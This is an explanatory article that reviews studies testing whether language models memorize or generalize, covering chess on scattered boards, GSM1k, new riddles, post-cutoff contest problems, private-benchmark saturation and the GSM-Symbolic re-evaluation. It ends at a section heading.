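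Each model received a chess position as a line of text and had to name the best move without a list of legal moves. Stockfish, a chess engine far stronger than any person, evaluated the position before and after the move. The difference is the centipawn loss, measured in hundredths of a pawn. The best move loses 0, and a loss of 300 is roughly the value of a knight or bishop. Pleiss and colleagues capped the loss at 1,000 and assigned that value to every illegal move.

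They used two baselines. One chose legal moves at random, so it followed the rules but had no skill. Some of the 13 language models tested in *ChessArena* (2026) lost to a random player. The other baseline was Leela Chess Zero (Lc0), a neural network engine that learned by playing against itself. With two seconds per position, it made no illegal moves and lost an average of 25 centipawns.

The newest models in the study were Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3 Flash, which the researchers tested at their lowest reasoning settings:

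| | Known | Random-play | Scattered |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Opus 4.6, illegal moves** | 2.2% | 17.0% | 72.0% |
| **Gemini 3 Flash, illegal moves** | 0.2% | 8.2% | 51.6% |
| **Claude Opus 4.6, average centipawn loss** | 34.8 | 434.1 | 829.7 |
| **Gemini 3 Flash, average centipawn loss** | 14.0 | 207.2 | 728.6 |

Claude's rate of illegal moves rose by more percentage points than Gemini's from known to scattered positions, but Gemini's rose by more in log-odds (6.3 against 4.7). Gemini's log-odds figure depends on a single illegal move in 500 known positions, so the difference in log-odds means little.

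OpenAI's models followed the same pattern. With illegal moves excluded, GPT-5 with minimal reasoning lost 26 centipawns on known positions, about a quarter of what random play lost. On scattered positions, neither it nor the older GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o beat random play, even when only their legal moves were counted.

The decline in move quality is weak evidence about familiarity, because good moves may be harder to find on the scattered boards. Dividing a model's loss by the loss from random play adjusts for how much a careless move loses, but not for how hard the best move is to find. Lc0, a very strong player, had an average loss that ranged from 3.9 to 53.7 across the three sets, a ratio of nearly 14 to 1. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning had a similar ratio, about 16 to 1, between scattered and known positions. Lc0 is not a perfect control, however, since scattered positions would also be rare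 in the games it learned from.

### What more reasoning changed

Pleiss and colleagues also tested GPT-5 with moderate reasoning. Its average loss fell from about 846 to 299 centipawns on scattered positions and from about 51 to 12 on known ones. The difference between the two sets shrank from about 795 centipawns to 287, but the ratio rose from about 16 to about 25.

The researchers emphasize the ratio and conclude that reasoning mainly amplifies memorization. Their results on the random-play positions fit this conclusion poorly. Reasoning cut the loss by 85.3% on those positions and by 77.2% on known positions, so the ratio between the two sets narrowed. If reasoning mostly helped the model use remembered positions, results on the known set should have improved more.

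They also point out that each token of reasoning brought a smaller relative gain on less familiar boards. Per 1,000 tokens, the loss fell by 22.5% on known positions and 3.8% on scattered ones. This comparison is biased against long answers, because the loss can't fall by more than 100%. GPT-5 averaged about 17,000 tokens per scattered position, so the loss would have had to fall by about 382% to match the rate for known positions.

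### Is legality equally hard everywhere?

Pleiss and colleagues give more weight to illegal moves than to centipawn loss. They accept that anyone might play weaker moves on an unfamiliar board, and they have no human results on their positions to show how much weaker. The rules for legal moves are the same in every position, and checking a move against them takes a limited procedure and no strategic judgment. They argue that an unfamiliar board should make a player who has learned the rules slower, but not more likely to break them.

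The same rules can still take more work to apply in some situations, such as adding 20-digit numbers instead of 2-digit ones. In *LUDOBENCH* (2026), a test based on the board game Ludo, the model Qwen-Plus made illegal moves 4% of the time overall but 43% of the time when the dice roll would carry a piece past the finish.

In chess, legality is harder to judge when the king is in check (under attack). The only legal moves are then those that move the king to safety, capture the attacker or block the attack. *Causal Masking on Spatial Data* (2025) found that positions in check form a separate group with few legal moves. A model that overlooks the check or guesses is therefore much more likely to make an illegal move. The side to move was in check in 54.0% of the scattered positions, but in only 3.4% of the random-play positions and 0.4% of the known ones.

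In one scattered position, White was in check and the best move was to move the king. GPT-5 with minimal reasoning proposed a knight capture that left the king in check. With moderate reasoning, it accounted for the check and chose a legal capture, but this move lost 992 centipawns.

In the researchers' breakdown, positions in check account for between 57% and 97% of each model's illegal moves on the scattered boards. GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made illegal moves in about 59 of the 270 scattered positions in check (21.9%) and about 2 of the 230 others (0.9%). For this model, the strange arrangement of the pieces caused almost no illegal moves unless the king was in check.

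But check does not explain the whole increase. In positions without check, every model made more illegal moves on scattered boards than on random-play boards. GPT-4o's rate, for example, rose from 32.7% to 51.7%. In the 17 random-play positions that were in check, GPT-5 with moderate reasoning made no illegal moves. If its true rate there were 21.9%, this would happen only about 1.5% of the time. Familiarity could explain the difference, but checks on scattered boards may also be harder to escape because long-range pieces have more open lines of attack.

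Claude's 72.0% is also partly due to truncated answers. Anthropic's interface requires a limit on answer length, which the researchers set at 1,024 tokens. On 200 of the scattered positions, Claude reached the limit after starting to write out its reasoning instead of giving the short answer the prompt required. It never reached the limit on known positions. Without the truncated answers, its illegal-move rate on scattered positions is 54.3%. Even if all 200 had ended in legal moves, the rate would be about 33%, still far above 2.2%.

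The text describing a scattered position may also split into less familiar tokens, so a model may misread the board before it applies any rules. Pleiss and colleagues consider this a failure to generalize too, but it differs from not having learned how the pieces move. They got the same pattern when they scored the moves in a second notation, but they did not vary the notation of the board.

### The missing human baseline

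Pleiss and colleagues cite *Chess Expertise Reflects Domain-specific Perceptual Processing* (Reingold and Sheridan, 2023) as evidence that people keep to the rules in unfamiliar conditions. In that experiment, 18 experts and 24 novices searched six small boards for one where two pieces attacked the king at once. The pieces appeared as the usual chess symbols or as letters. Letters slowed the players, but both groups' error rates stayed below 1%.

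The task in this experiment was much easier than finding a legal move on a scattered board. Each board had 16 squares and three pieces, with the king always in a corner. The letters made the pieces look unfamiliar but did not change how they were arranged.

Bilalić, Langner and colleagues (2010), in *Mechanisms and Neural Basis of Object and Pattern Recognition*, used full boards with 15 to 18 randomly placed pieces. Experts still outperformed novices, even though they could no longer rely on familiar patterns. But the players only had to decide whether a board held exactly four knights and bishops, which requires recognizing the pieces but does not require checking whether a move is legal.

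### Chess models with known training data

Small models trained only on chess allow a cleaner comparison, because researchers know every position in the training corpus. In *Generalization or Memorization?*, Tang (2026) trained versions of a 25-million-parameter model on different data and tested them on the same puzzles, so the test was equally hard for each. A version trained on 13.3 million puzzle positions gave legal moves 98.5% of the time. Another, trained on 54,681 positions from games between chess engines, did so 28.3% of the time. Tang attributes the difference to the type of position, but the puzzle-trained version also trained on over 240 times as many positions and 20 times as many tokens.

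Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025) found in *Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* that a model can mostly follow the rules on boards unlike any it was trained on. They trained a 270-million-parameter transformer on about 525 million positions, after removing every position with extra pieces of one type or with a side's two bishops on the same colour of square. The model's moves were always legal on ordinary test positions, and legal 96% to 99.6% of the time on most sets of unfamiliar positions.

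On the strangest boards, which had up to 15 white knights and 4 white rooks, legality fell to 90.2%. Black had only a king on these boards, so White could not be in check, and no white piece had to stay in place to protect its king. Those restrictions complicated the scattered positions, but they can't explain the drop here. The drop is good evidence that strangeness itself causes some illegal moves, although the many white pieces also blocked more squares. It was about 10 points, much smaller than the drops for Claude and Gemini.

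### Newer models

*Game Arena* (Doerschuk-Tiberi, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models than Pleiss and colleagues did. Leading models from February 2026 played full chess games against each other without a list of legal moves. After an illegal or badly formatted move, a model got up to three retries. Gemini 3 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash needed fewer than 0.2 retries per game on average, and GPT-5.2 usually needed well under one. DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Haiku 4.5 always needed more than five.

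Most chess games reach positions that no database contains. When Pleiss and colleagues simulated 50 games between strong engines, database coverage fell quickly after the opening and was lowest around move 30. The strongest models in Game Arena must therefore have made legal moves in many positions that were not in their training data. Those positions still resembled ordinary chess, so the models' legal moves there do not show how they would do on boards with scattered pieces.

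Weaker models made most of their illegal moves late in the game. In games with many retries, only about 10% to 20% came in the first half. Doerschuk-Tiberi and colleagues suggest that memorized openings are part of the reason, and list failing to respond to check as a common error. Late positions are less familiar and more likely to involve check, so the timing does not show how much each contributes to the errors.

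Two tests from October 2026 include even newer models. *Finding the Move Is Not Winning the Game* (2026) uses Chinese chess. One type of move made up 95.5% of Gemini 3.1 Pro's first moves and 84.6% of Claude Opus 4.7's, compared with about 11% under random legal play. The models were clearly not moving at random, but this result does not compare familiar positions with unfamiliar ones.

*Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) gave models a list of the legal moves and still found that the rate of illegal answers varied widely, possibly because of bad formatting. Pleiss and colleagues propose listing the legal moves in a future version of their own test. A model would then no longer have to work out which moves are legal, so any remaining illegal answers would point to a problem with format or instructions. They also propose comparing rare and common positions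 with the same material and number of legal moves, which would remove much of the difference that being in check creates.

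## New and withheld test questions

Researchers can test a model on unfamiliar questions by using ones that were not public when the model's developers collected its training data. They write new questions to match an old set, sort questions by whether they appeared before or after the model's cutoff date, or keep questions private.

| Design | What researchers compare | Assumption about difficulty |
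|---|---|---|
| **Matched new questions** | A published benchmark and a newly written set | The writers reproduced the difficulty of the old questions |
| **Sorting by date** | Questions from before and after the cutoff | This year's contest is as hard as last year's |
| **Private questions** | A published benchmark and an unpublished one | The two benchmarks are equally hard |

Researchers can also interpret a private benchmark score on its own, without assuming anything about difficulty, but then they can't tell how much familiarity raised the scores on public benchmarks. In all three designs, the kind of task usually stays familiar. For example, a model given a newly written word problem may have been trained on thousands of other word problems.

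### A second GSM8K

The company Scale AI spent about $180,000 on GSM1k, a set of 1,205 new problems that imitates GSM8K. *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (Zhang, Da and colleagues, 2024) describes how the team matched the difficulty of the two sets. Each writer saw three GSM8K problems that took the same number of steps to solve, then wrote a new problem that took that many steps, without help from a language model. Other people solved each new problem without seeing the writer's answer, and the team discarded the problem if their answers differed. The new problems tended to have slightly larger answers than those in GSM8K, so the team also dropped some problems until the answer sizes matched.

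They then checked how closely GSM1k matched GSM8K. When 19 people tried to pick out one GSM1k problem from among four GSM8K problems, they succeeded 21.8% of the time, close to the 20% expected from guessing. In 15 minutes, 14 people solved an average of 4.07 GSM8K problems and 4.36 GSM1k problems. GSM1k therefore seems no harder, though 14 people are too few to detect a small difference. Two models trained on data from before GSM8K existed also did about equally well on both sets. GPT-2's result is weak evidence, however, because its largest version solved under 1% of either set and could hardly have done worse on GSM1k.

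| Model | GSM8K | GSM1k | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Yi-6B-Chat** | 43.7% | 35.7% | 8.0 |
| **Math-Shepherd-Mistral-7B** | 82.6% | 75.4% | 7.2 |
| **Llama 3 8B Instruct** | 75.2% | 69.0% | 6.2 |
| **GPT-4o** | 93.1% | 92.9% | 0.2 |
| **Mistral Large** | 85.3% | 85.4% | −0.1 |
| **Claude 3 Opus** | 80.2% | 82.4% | −2.2 |
| **Gemini 1.5 Flash** | 79.7% | 83.5% | −3.8 |

Yi-6B-Chat and Gemini 1.5 Flash are at opposite ends of the range. Discover Magazine's *How Leaky Datasets Undermine AI Math Reasoning Claims* quotes drops of up to 13%, but the revised paper gives a maximum of 8%. The leading models of the time, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, showed almost no gap or did slightly better on the new problems. Most of the smaller Phi and Mistral models did worse on the new problems. Phi-2 had a gap of about 6 points but still solved just over half of them.

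A single model's gap between GSM8K and GSM1k can depend heavily on the prompt. DeepSeek-Math 7B scored 18.7% on GSM8K with the standard prompt and did 3.1 points better on GSM1k. When the prompt used different worked examples and a different answer format, it scored 76.0% on GSM8K and did 6.4 points worse on GSM1k. The pattern across model families was more stable.

Zhang and colleagues offer two explanations for the leading models' results. The models may have reasoned well enough to solve new problems even if they had trained on GSM8K, or their developers may have filtered the training data more carefully. The researchers favour the first explanation, because Mistral Large was the only Mistral model without a gap, and Mistral is unlikely to have filtered the data more carefully for just one model. If they are right, a gap of zero does not show that a model was never trained on the test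 questions.

A gap doesn't prove contamination either. Models that gave the text of GSM8K a higher probability tended to have larger gaps, but the correlation was only 0.36. The Llemma models had a few GSM8K problems in their published training data and had almost no gap. Math-Shepherd gave the text a fairly low probability but had one of the largest gaps. Its training rewarded correct steps in synthetic solutions, which may have taught it GSM8K's reasoning patterns even if the questions weren't in its training data. Developers may also have collected similar problems for training, or released whichever version of a model did best on GSM8K.

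### Little-known and newly written riddles

A *xiehouyu* is a Chinese riddle in two parts. The speaker says only the first part, such as "Confucius moves house", and the listener has to work out the second. Confucius was a scholar, so he moves "nothing but books". The word for "book" sounds like the word for "lose", so the riddle describes someone who does nothing but lose.

Hu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning or Memorization*, took 900 riddles from a dictionary and had linguistics students write new ones that depend on words that sound alike. Three of the researchers reviewed the new riddles and kept 243. More than 100 native speakers then chose each riddle's meaning from four options and rated how well they knew the riddle. The study mainly compares the new riddles with the 288 dictionary riddles of the same type that people rated as unfamiliar.

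| | Little-known | New | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **People** | 71.5% | 68.6% | 2.9 |
| **Six leading Chinese models, average** | 90.6% | 67.0% | 23.6 |
| **Six leading US models, average** | 82.7% | 77.5% | about 5 |
| **DeepSeek-V3.2** | 95.8% | 64.9% | 30.9 |
| **Gemini 3.1 Pro** | 92.4% | 92.6% | −0.2 |

The human result suggests that the two sets are similarly hard, because people mostly had to work out the answers in both. They scored 99.0% on the few riddles of this type that they knew well, so the task is trivial when people can recall the answer. If the new riddles had required much more work, people's scores should have fallen too. The new riddles may even be slightly easier to work out if people remembered some of the little-known ones. Compared with people, the Chinese models lost an extra 21 points, or about 1.4 in log-odds, so the gap appears on both scales.

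Riddles that are equally hard for people might not be equally hard for a language model, which learns about sounds mainly through text. Gemini scored no lower on the new riddles than on the old ones, which makes such a difference less likely. The Chinese models also wrote 40.6% more tokens on the new riddles than on the little-known ones, while the US models wrote 1.8% more.

Hu and colleagues suggest that Chinese developers trained on more Chinese text and that their models memorized more of the little-known riddles. But the researchers had no access to the training data, and the two groups of models also differ in size and openness. Not all Chinese models show the gap. The older Qwen2.5-72B scored 46.2% on the little-known riddles and 44.2% on the new ones. The gap is also only a lower bound on memorization, because a model that had memorized the old riddles but could have solved them anyway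 would show no gap. Most of the new riddles also reuse a pair of similar-sounding words from an existing riddle, so remembering the old riddle may help with the new one.

### Contests before and after the cutoff

Writing matched questions takes a lot of work, but contests produce new questions every week or every year. *Data Contamination Through the Lens of Time* (2023) used problems from the programming contest site Codeforces and the mathematical puzzle site Project Euler because both had published problems long before the models' cutoff dates and continued to do so afterwards. Comparing an old benchmark with a separate newer one would be less reliable, since the two may differ in many ways besides their dates.

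*LiveCodeBench* (Jain, Han and colleagues, 2024) collects 511 problems from contests held between May 2023 and May 2024 on three sites, including LeetCode. It scores each model only on problems that appeared after the model's cutoff date, or after its release if the developer hasn't published a cutoff. A DeepSeek coding model did much worse on LeetCode problems from September 2023 onwards, and GPT-4o did much worse on those from November 2023 onwards. These dates match the DeepSeek model's release and GPT-4o's cutoff. Harder contests should have lowered both models' scores at the same time, so the different dates are good evidence that the models had been exposed to the older problems.

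The proportions of problems the sites labeled easy and hard also changed little. By the paper's counts, 35% of the problems from before September 2023 were labeled easy and 22% hard, compared with 36% and 25% afterwards. This doesn't rule out a gradual change in what a site calls easy.

*Perish or Flourish?* (2026) compares GPT-4o's pass rates across programming languages on tasks from before and after its training cutoff. In Java, the model passed 52.0% of the earlier tasks but only 32.8% of the later ones. Its rate in Scala dropped too, from 35.8% to 21.6%. In OCaml and Haskell, which are less common in training data, it was low throughout and did not fall. If the Java and Scala rates fell because the later tasks were harder, the OCaml and Haskell rates should have fallen too, unless they were already too low to fall much.

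Mathematics contests come with human results, so Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025), in *MathArena*, compare models with the students who took the same exam. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model beat 90% of students on the 2025 exam. If beating 90% of students in 2024 took a score of 70%, the model would be expected to score 70% on the 2024 exam. If it scored 85%, it did 15 points better than predicted. On AIME 2024, many models scored 10% to 20% above the scores predicted this way, which Balunovic and colleagues consider a strong sign of contamination.

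Like Shojaee and colleagues' comparison of the two exams, this assumes the students were equally strong in both years. The AIME also has only 30 problems a year, so one problem that happens to suit the models can raise all their scores by about 3 percentage points.

Contest questions don't stay new for long. GPT-5 scored 95.0% on the 2025 AIME, but OpenAI released the model about six months after the exam. MathArena marks such results because the model may have trained on the problems.

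### When the decline after the cutoff disappears

In *Test of Time*, Zhang, Dev and colleagues (2026) found that how researchers write a question can determine whether scores fall after a model's training cutoff. They collected 20,277 mathematics and physics preprints from a 26-month period and used OpenAI's o4-mini to turn theorems from some of them into 1,643 multi-step questions. They then tested eight models with different cutoff dates. Accuracy was on average 2.2 points higher on questions from papers after the cutoff, though it should have been lower if having the papers in training helped.

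The researchers then removed five terms from the abstracts of 400 of the same papers and asked three models to fill in the blanks. Another model graded the answers, and accuracy fell after the cutoff for all three, by 0.7 to 2.3 points. On abstracts from an earlier study, accuracy fell by 3.5 to 5.3 points for three other models. These declines are small, and one of the two automatic text-matching scores rose slightly for one model, but most of the scores fell.

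Rewording had a similar effect on LiveCodeBench. When o4-mini reworded 400 problems so that the same programs would still solve them, the clear decline for GPT-4 and GPT-4o disappeared. On multiple-choice questions about dated news events, rewording reduced the decline but didn't always remove it. For example, GPT-4o-mini's drop shrank from 7.6 points to 5.0.

To look for a cause, Zhang, Dev and colleagues used OLMo 2 7B, whose training data is public, and chose 40 papers it had trained on. They used influence functions, which estimate how much giving a training document slightly more weight would change the probability of an answer. Among 10,000 training documents, the source paper ranked as most influential for 77.5% of the fill-in-the-blank questions but only 17.5% of the rewritten ones. They interpret this as a sign that the model recalls the paper when it sees the original wording. But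 the fill-in-the-blank questions share most of their text with the abstracts, which could raise the influence estimate even if recall did not produce the answer.

A decline after the cutoff is therefore better evidence that a model remembers particular wording than that it has learned the underlying material. The lack of a decline is weak evidence that the training data was clean, since the 40 papers were certainly in OLMo 2's training data but the rewritten questions rarely led back to them. Training on similar questions can also raise scores on both old and new questions, as it did in the experiments by Spiesberger and colleagues, and a comparison by date would not detect this. A change in difficulty could also hide a decline. Zhang, Dev and colleagues suggest that the growing number of preprints may include more trivial results, which would make later questions easier.

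### Private benchmarks

Keeping questions private should prevent models from training on them, regardless of when the questions were written. Balunovic and colleagues object that outsiders can't verify the results and that the owners can give some companies access and not others. One of their examples is FrontierMath, a private set of very hard mathematics problems.

Secrecy is also incomplete, because testing a commercial model usually means sending the questions to its developer's servers. Scale AI did this with GSM1k, assuming that developers don't usually train on such data. As a precaution, it held back some finished problems from the test. If the test problems leaked, a model trained on them should do better on them than on the reserved ones.

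If contamination were the main reason that benchmarks stop being useful, private ones should last longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, looked for this in 60 benchmarks. They call a benchmark saturated when its scores no longer separate the best models and those models are close to the highest score they can reach. They measure this with an index:

*S* = exp(−*R*²), where *R* = (best score − fifth-best score) / standard error of the difference

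*S* is close to 1 when the top five models are nearly tied. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 had high or very high saturation (*S* of at least 0.7). Private and public benchmarks did not differ meaningfully in saturation, and Akhtar and colleagues conclude that secrecy alone does not prevent it.

Their evidence for this is weak, because only 4 of the 60 benchmarks were private. Even if none of those 4 had been saturated, 4 benchmarks picked at random from the 60 would all be unsaturated about 6% of the time. The study also compared benchmarks at one point in time and did not follow how quickly each one saturated.

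The index depends on a debatable choice. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating, the researchers calculated the standard error as if each benchmark had only the square root of its number of questions. On MATH-500, the top five models scored between 98.2% and 99.2%, which gives an index of 0.92. With all 500 questions counted, the index would be about 0.14, which the researchers class as low. When they varied this choice, the order of the benchmarks changed much less than their labels.

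A benchmark's age and number of questions were the most consistent predictors of saturation. The effect of size is partly built into the formula, because a larger test has a smaller standard error. The effect of age was modest. About 43% of benchmarks under two years old were saturated, compared with 55% of those over five.

### Why private benchmarks may saturate too

One possible explanation is that contamination matters little because strong models can solve the questions anyway. The leading models' results on GSM1k fit this, but the riddles show that it isn't true in general. Four of the six Chinese models lost more than 20 points on the new riddles in 2026, long after GSM1k. Memory probably makes less difference when a model can already solve almost every question, as with grade-school arithmetic. The saturation index is a poor test of this explanation because the differences between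 the top five scores would not change if contamination raised them all by the same amount.

Private questions may also have leaked, through testing or through companies with special access. Ties among the best models on a saturated benchmark don't prove a leak, since those models may be about equally capable. Comparing scores with those on a reserve set, like the one Scale AI kept, would be much better evidence.

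Practice on the same kind of question explains more of the results, and it doesn't require a leak. Developers can train on problems that resemble a private test once they know its format and subject. Akhtar and colleagues similarly attribute the closeness of the best models' scores to years of work towards a fixed target. Saturation also affects benchmarks that regularly add new questions. LiveCodeBench had a saturation index of 0.77, and LiveBench had 0.99. However, LiveBench's top models were tied at about 79%, so they had not mastered the test.

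Better general reasoning would also help models answer new questions of a familiar kind, so a near-zero gap between GSM8k and GSM1k scores can't distinguish it from practice on similar questions.

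## Variants generated from templates and rules

GSM1k cost Scale AI about $150 per question, and a leak would make the whole set familiar to models trained on it. A program can produce similar questions for almost nothing and generate a new set for every test. It needs a template with slots, constraints on the values that fill the slots, and a formula for the answer. Many generators also let the user set the size of the problem.

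Here is a small template:

> {Name} has {n} {items} and packs them into boxes of {k}. {Name} then sells {m} boxes. How many boxes are left?

The answer is *n*/*k* − *m*. One constraint is that *k* divides *n* exactly, since 85 candles in boxes of 6 would leave one box partly full. Another is that *m* is smaller than *n*/*k*, so that nobody sells more boxes than they have. The program might produce these two questions:

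- Mia has 84 candles and packs them into boxes of 6. Mia then sells 9 boxes. How many boxes are left? (84/6 − 9 = 5)
- Omar has 135 lemons and packs them into boxes of 15. Omar then sells 2 boxes. How many boxes are left? (135/15 − 2 = 7)

A size setting could control the number of sales. With five sales instead of one, the solution takes six steps instead of two.

If *k* runs from 2 to 20 and the number of full boxes from 3 to 20, the constraints allow 3,591 sets of numbers. With 40 names and 25 items, that makes about 3.6 million questions. A model is unlikely to have seen any particular question, so it probably can't recall the answer. But every question takes the same two steps, division and then subtraction, so generating new questions doesn't remove familiarity with the template or the kind of task.

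### How much an unseen question tests

Training a model on the same kind of question as a benchmark's test can raise its score almost as much as training it on the test itself. In *Rethinking RL Evaluation*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used reinforcement learning to train two versions of each of two small Qwen2.5 models, one on a benchmark's official training questions and the other on its test questions. On the test for HeadQA, a set of healthcare exam questions, the larger model scored 52.2% before training, 75.1% after training on the official training questions and 75.6% after training on the test questions. On GSM8K, its scores were 88.4%, 91.1% and 91.8%.

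Chen and colleagues conclude that unseen questions no longer measure generalization for models trained this way. A more favorable interpretation is that reinforcement learning mostly taught the models a skill that applies to new questions of the same kind, rather than individual answers. Imitation training had a different result, with the larger model scoring 64.2% on MATH after imitating answers to the test questions but only 42.0% after imitating worked solutions to the training questions.

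In another of their experiments, the skill did not carry over to problems unlike the training set. They trained a model on 2,000 mathematics problems that were close in meaning, as measured by embeddings. On the 80 test problems nearest to that group, its correct answers rose from 23 to 37. On the 80 farthest away, they fell from 38 to 36, which shows no sign of a benefit but is too small a drop to show harm.

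### GSM-Symbolic

The best-known study of this kind is *GSM-Symbolic* (Mirzadeh, Alizadeh and colleagues, 2024), which turned 100 GSM8K test questions into templates and generated 50 variants of each. This produced 50 sets of 100 questions, each containing one variant of every original question. Automated checks confirmed that the original values satisfied every constraint and produced the original answer. The researchers also read ten variants from each template and re-examined any question that fewer than two models got right.

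They tested 25 models, showing each one eight solved examples first. These are five of the results:

| Model | Originals | Variants | One added clause | Two added clauses | Irrelevant clause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Phi-2** | 53.0% | 41.4% | 23.3% | 8.9% | 11.2% |
| **Gemma 2 9B, instruction-tuned** | 87.0% | 79.1% | 68.1% | 41.8% | 22.3% |
| **Llama 3 8B, instruction-tuned** | 74.0% | 74.6% | 53.8% | 28.3% | 18.6% |
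| **GPT-4o** | 95.0% | 94.9% | 93.9% | 88.0% | 63.1% |
| **o1-preview** | 96.0% | 92.7% | 95.4% | 94.0% | 77.4% |

Of the 25 models, 22 scored lower on the variants than on the originals. Scores stayed closer to the original scores when only names changed than when numbers changed. Mirzadeh and colleagues suggested that some GSM8K questions had leaked into training data. They also offered a much broader hypothesis, that current language models can't reason logically and instead try to reproduce solution steps from their training data.

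The broad conclusion rests partly on the last three columns of the table, but those columns don't measure variant gaps, because their questions require more work. An added clause usually means another step. In the irrelevant-clause set, a typical question says that Oliver picked some kiwis on Sunday, "but five of them were a bit smaller than average". Both o1-mini and Llama 3 8B subtracted the five small kiwis. The solver has to decide what to ignore, which ordinary school problems rarely require. The mistake looks like a habit learned from word problems in which every number matters. But in the same table, o1-preview did about as well with two added clauses as with none, which is a counterexample to the broad conclusion.

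### The 2026 re-evaluation

Długosz, Oliveira and Díaz-Rodríguez (2026), in *The Importance of Being Statistically Earnest*, reran the test on 20 of the 25 models. They left out OpenAI's four models, mainly because of cost, and one Phi-3 model that they could not run on their hardware. The 20 they tested were open models with 2 to 27 billion parameters.

The analysis was meant to identify which drops in accuracy were larger than chance would produce. The 5,000 variants come from only 100 templates, so their results are not independent. A model that misreads one template may fail all 50 of its variants for the same reason. For 56 of the 100 templates, for example, Gemma 2 27B got the original and all 50 variants right or got all of them wrong.

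A mixed-effects model allows for this grouping. The fuller of the two that Długosz and colleagues used is, in statisticians' shorthand:

Correct ~ Variant + γ + (1 | Id)

Written out, it is:

log-odds of a correct answer = *β*₀ + *β*₁ × Variant + *β*₂ × γ + *u*(Id)

The outcome, "Correct", is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. "Variant" is 1 for a generated question and 0 for an original. Its coefficient, *β*₁, is the change in the log-odds of a right answer from an original question to a variant of the same template with equally large numbers. The variable γ measures how large the numbers are, and *β*₂ is the change in log-odds for each one-unit increase in γ.

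"Id" identifies the template, and (1 | Id) gives each template its own starting level, *u*(Id). This level works like the difficulty *b* in item response theory with the sign reversed, because an easy template has a high level. *β*₁ and *β*₂ are fixed effects, so they each have one value for all templates. The starting levels are random effects, which the model treats as 100 draws from a bell curve whose spread it estimates.

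γ is the sum of the base-10 logarithms of all whole numbers written in digits in a question. A question containing 12 and 5 has γ = 1.08 + 0.70 = 1.78. One containing 348 and 75 has γ = 2.54 + 1.88 = 4.42. Each extra digit in a number adds about 1 to γ.

Number size matters because the variants contained larger numbers than the originals. Długosz and colleagues compared the two sets with the Kolmogorov–Smirnov statistic, the largest gap between two cumulative distributions, and got 0.12. This could mean, for example, that 70% of the numbers in the originals were at or below some value, compared with 58% in the variants. A difference this large would almost never arise by chance.

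Mirzadeh and colleagues noticed part of this. They reported that the variants had more three-digit answers, but argued that modern models handle such numbers almost perfectly. Their figures are still consistent with a modest effect on accuracy. In Gemma 2 9B's written solutions, 98.9% of the equations were correct on GSM8K and 98.3% on the variants. If a solution contains four equations, the chance of at least one error rises from 4.3% to 6.6%, which would account for about 2 of the 8 points this model lost.

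### What remained after the correction

Without γ in the formula, 8 of the 20 models did statistically significantly worse on the variants, and none did significantly better. If the variants made no difference to any model, about one in 20 would cross the 5% threshold by chance. The Holm–Bonferroni correction adjusts for running many tests by multiplying the smallest *p*-value by 20, the next by 19, and so on. After this correction, only phi-2's drop remained significant.

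Adding γ left four of the eight significant, and again only phi-2 after the correction for multiple tests. An odds ratio below 1 in this table means that the model did worse on the variants:

| Model | Originals | Variants | Odds ratio | Odds ratio with γ | Significant with γ? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Phi-2** | 60.0% | 39.7% | 0.23 | 0.31 | Yes |
| **Gemma 2 9B** | 69.0% | 61.1% | 0.43 | 0.40 | Yes |
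| **Llama 3 8B** | 55.0% | 47.4% | 0.49 | 0.45 | Yes |
| **Mathstral 7B** | 82.0% | 75.1% | 0.47 | 0.49 | Yes |
| **Phi-3.5-mini** | 87.0% | 79.4% | 0.33 | 0.59 | No |
| **Gemma 2B** | 19.0% | 12.0% | 0.42 | 0.49 | No |
| **Gemma 7B, instruction-tuned** | 31.0% | 22.8% | 0.50 | 0.58 | No |
| **Mistral 7B Instruct v0.1** | 36.0% | 27.5% | 0.50 | 0.66 | No |

For phi-2, an odds ratio of 0.23 means that an 80% chance of solving an original problem would drop to about 48% on a variant.

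This seriously weakens the claim that language models in general fail on reworded arithmetic, but it does not show that the variants made no difference. Scores fell for 19 of the 20 models, by an average of 5.3 points across all 20, and a test with only 100 originals can easily miss a fall of that size. For one Phi-3 model, the plausible range for the odds ratio runs from 0.13 to 1.56, or from a very large fall to a clear rise. However, the 19 falls aren't independent, because all the models answered the same 100 originals. If those happened to have convenient numbers, every model would have scored higher on them.

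A result can also lose statistical significance while most of the effect remains. Adding γ to the formula moved Gemma 2B's odds ratio only from 0.42 to 0.49, but that was enough to make it non-significant. Phi-3.5-mini is a better example of number size explaining the effect, since its odds ratio moved much closer to 1.

γ is a rough measure of arithmetic difficulty, too. The numbers in 20 × 30 give a γ of 2.78 and those in 27 × 38 give 3.01, although the second product takes several more steps. A better check is to take the arithmetic away. Długosz and colleagues asked the eight models to write a short Python function, which a computer then ran. Phi-2's 20-point fall vanished, with 63.0% on the originals and 66.6% on the variants. When it had to write its solutions in words under headings such as "Given" and "To find", it still fell from 63.0% to 46.0%.

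Phi-2's problem therefore seems to be mostly arithmetic. This fits its result on GSM1k, where Scale AI had matched the size of the answers and phi-2 lost only about 6 points. Familiarity may still have contributed, because phi-2 could have got the sums in the original problems right partly by remembering them. For Gemma 2 9B and Mathstral, the fall appeared only with the original prompt, and number size explained little of it. The researchers found no explanation except that these models were repeating learned patterns, though they accept that sensitivity to the prompt's format could produce the same result.

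The two studies report very different results for some models. In the original, Gemma 7B fell from 50.0% to 25.6%, while in the re-evaluation it fell from 48.0% to 47.7%. Długosz and colleagues mainly suspect that the studies used different model versions. A mistake in the original table could also explain the gap, since the table gives five base models exactly the same variant scores and standard deviations as their instruction-tuned versions. The largest fall in that table (Gemma 7B) and the largest rise (Llama 3 8B) both come from these pairs.

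### The reply on statistical testing

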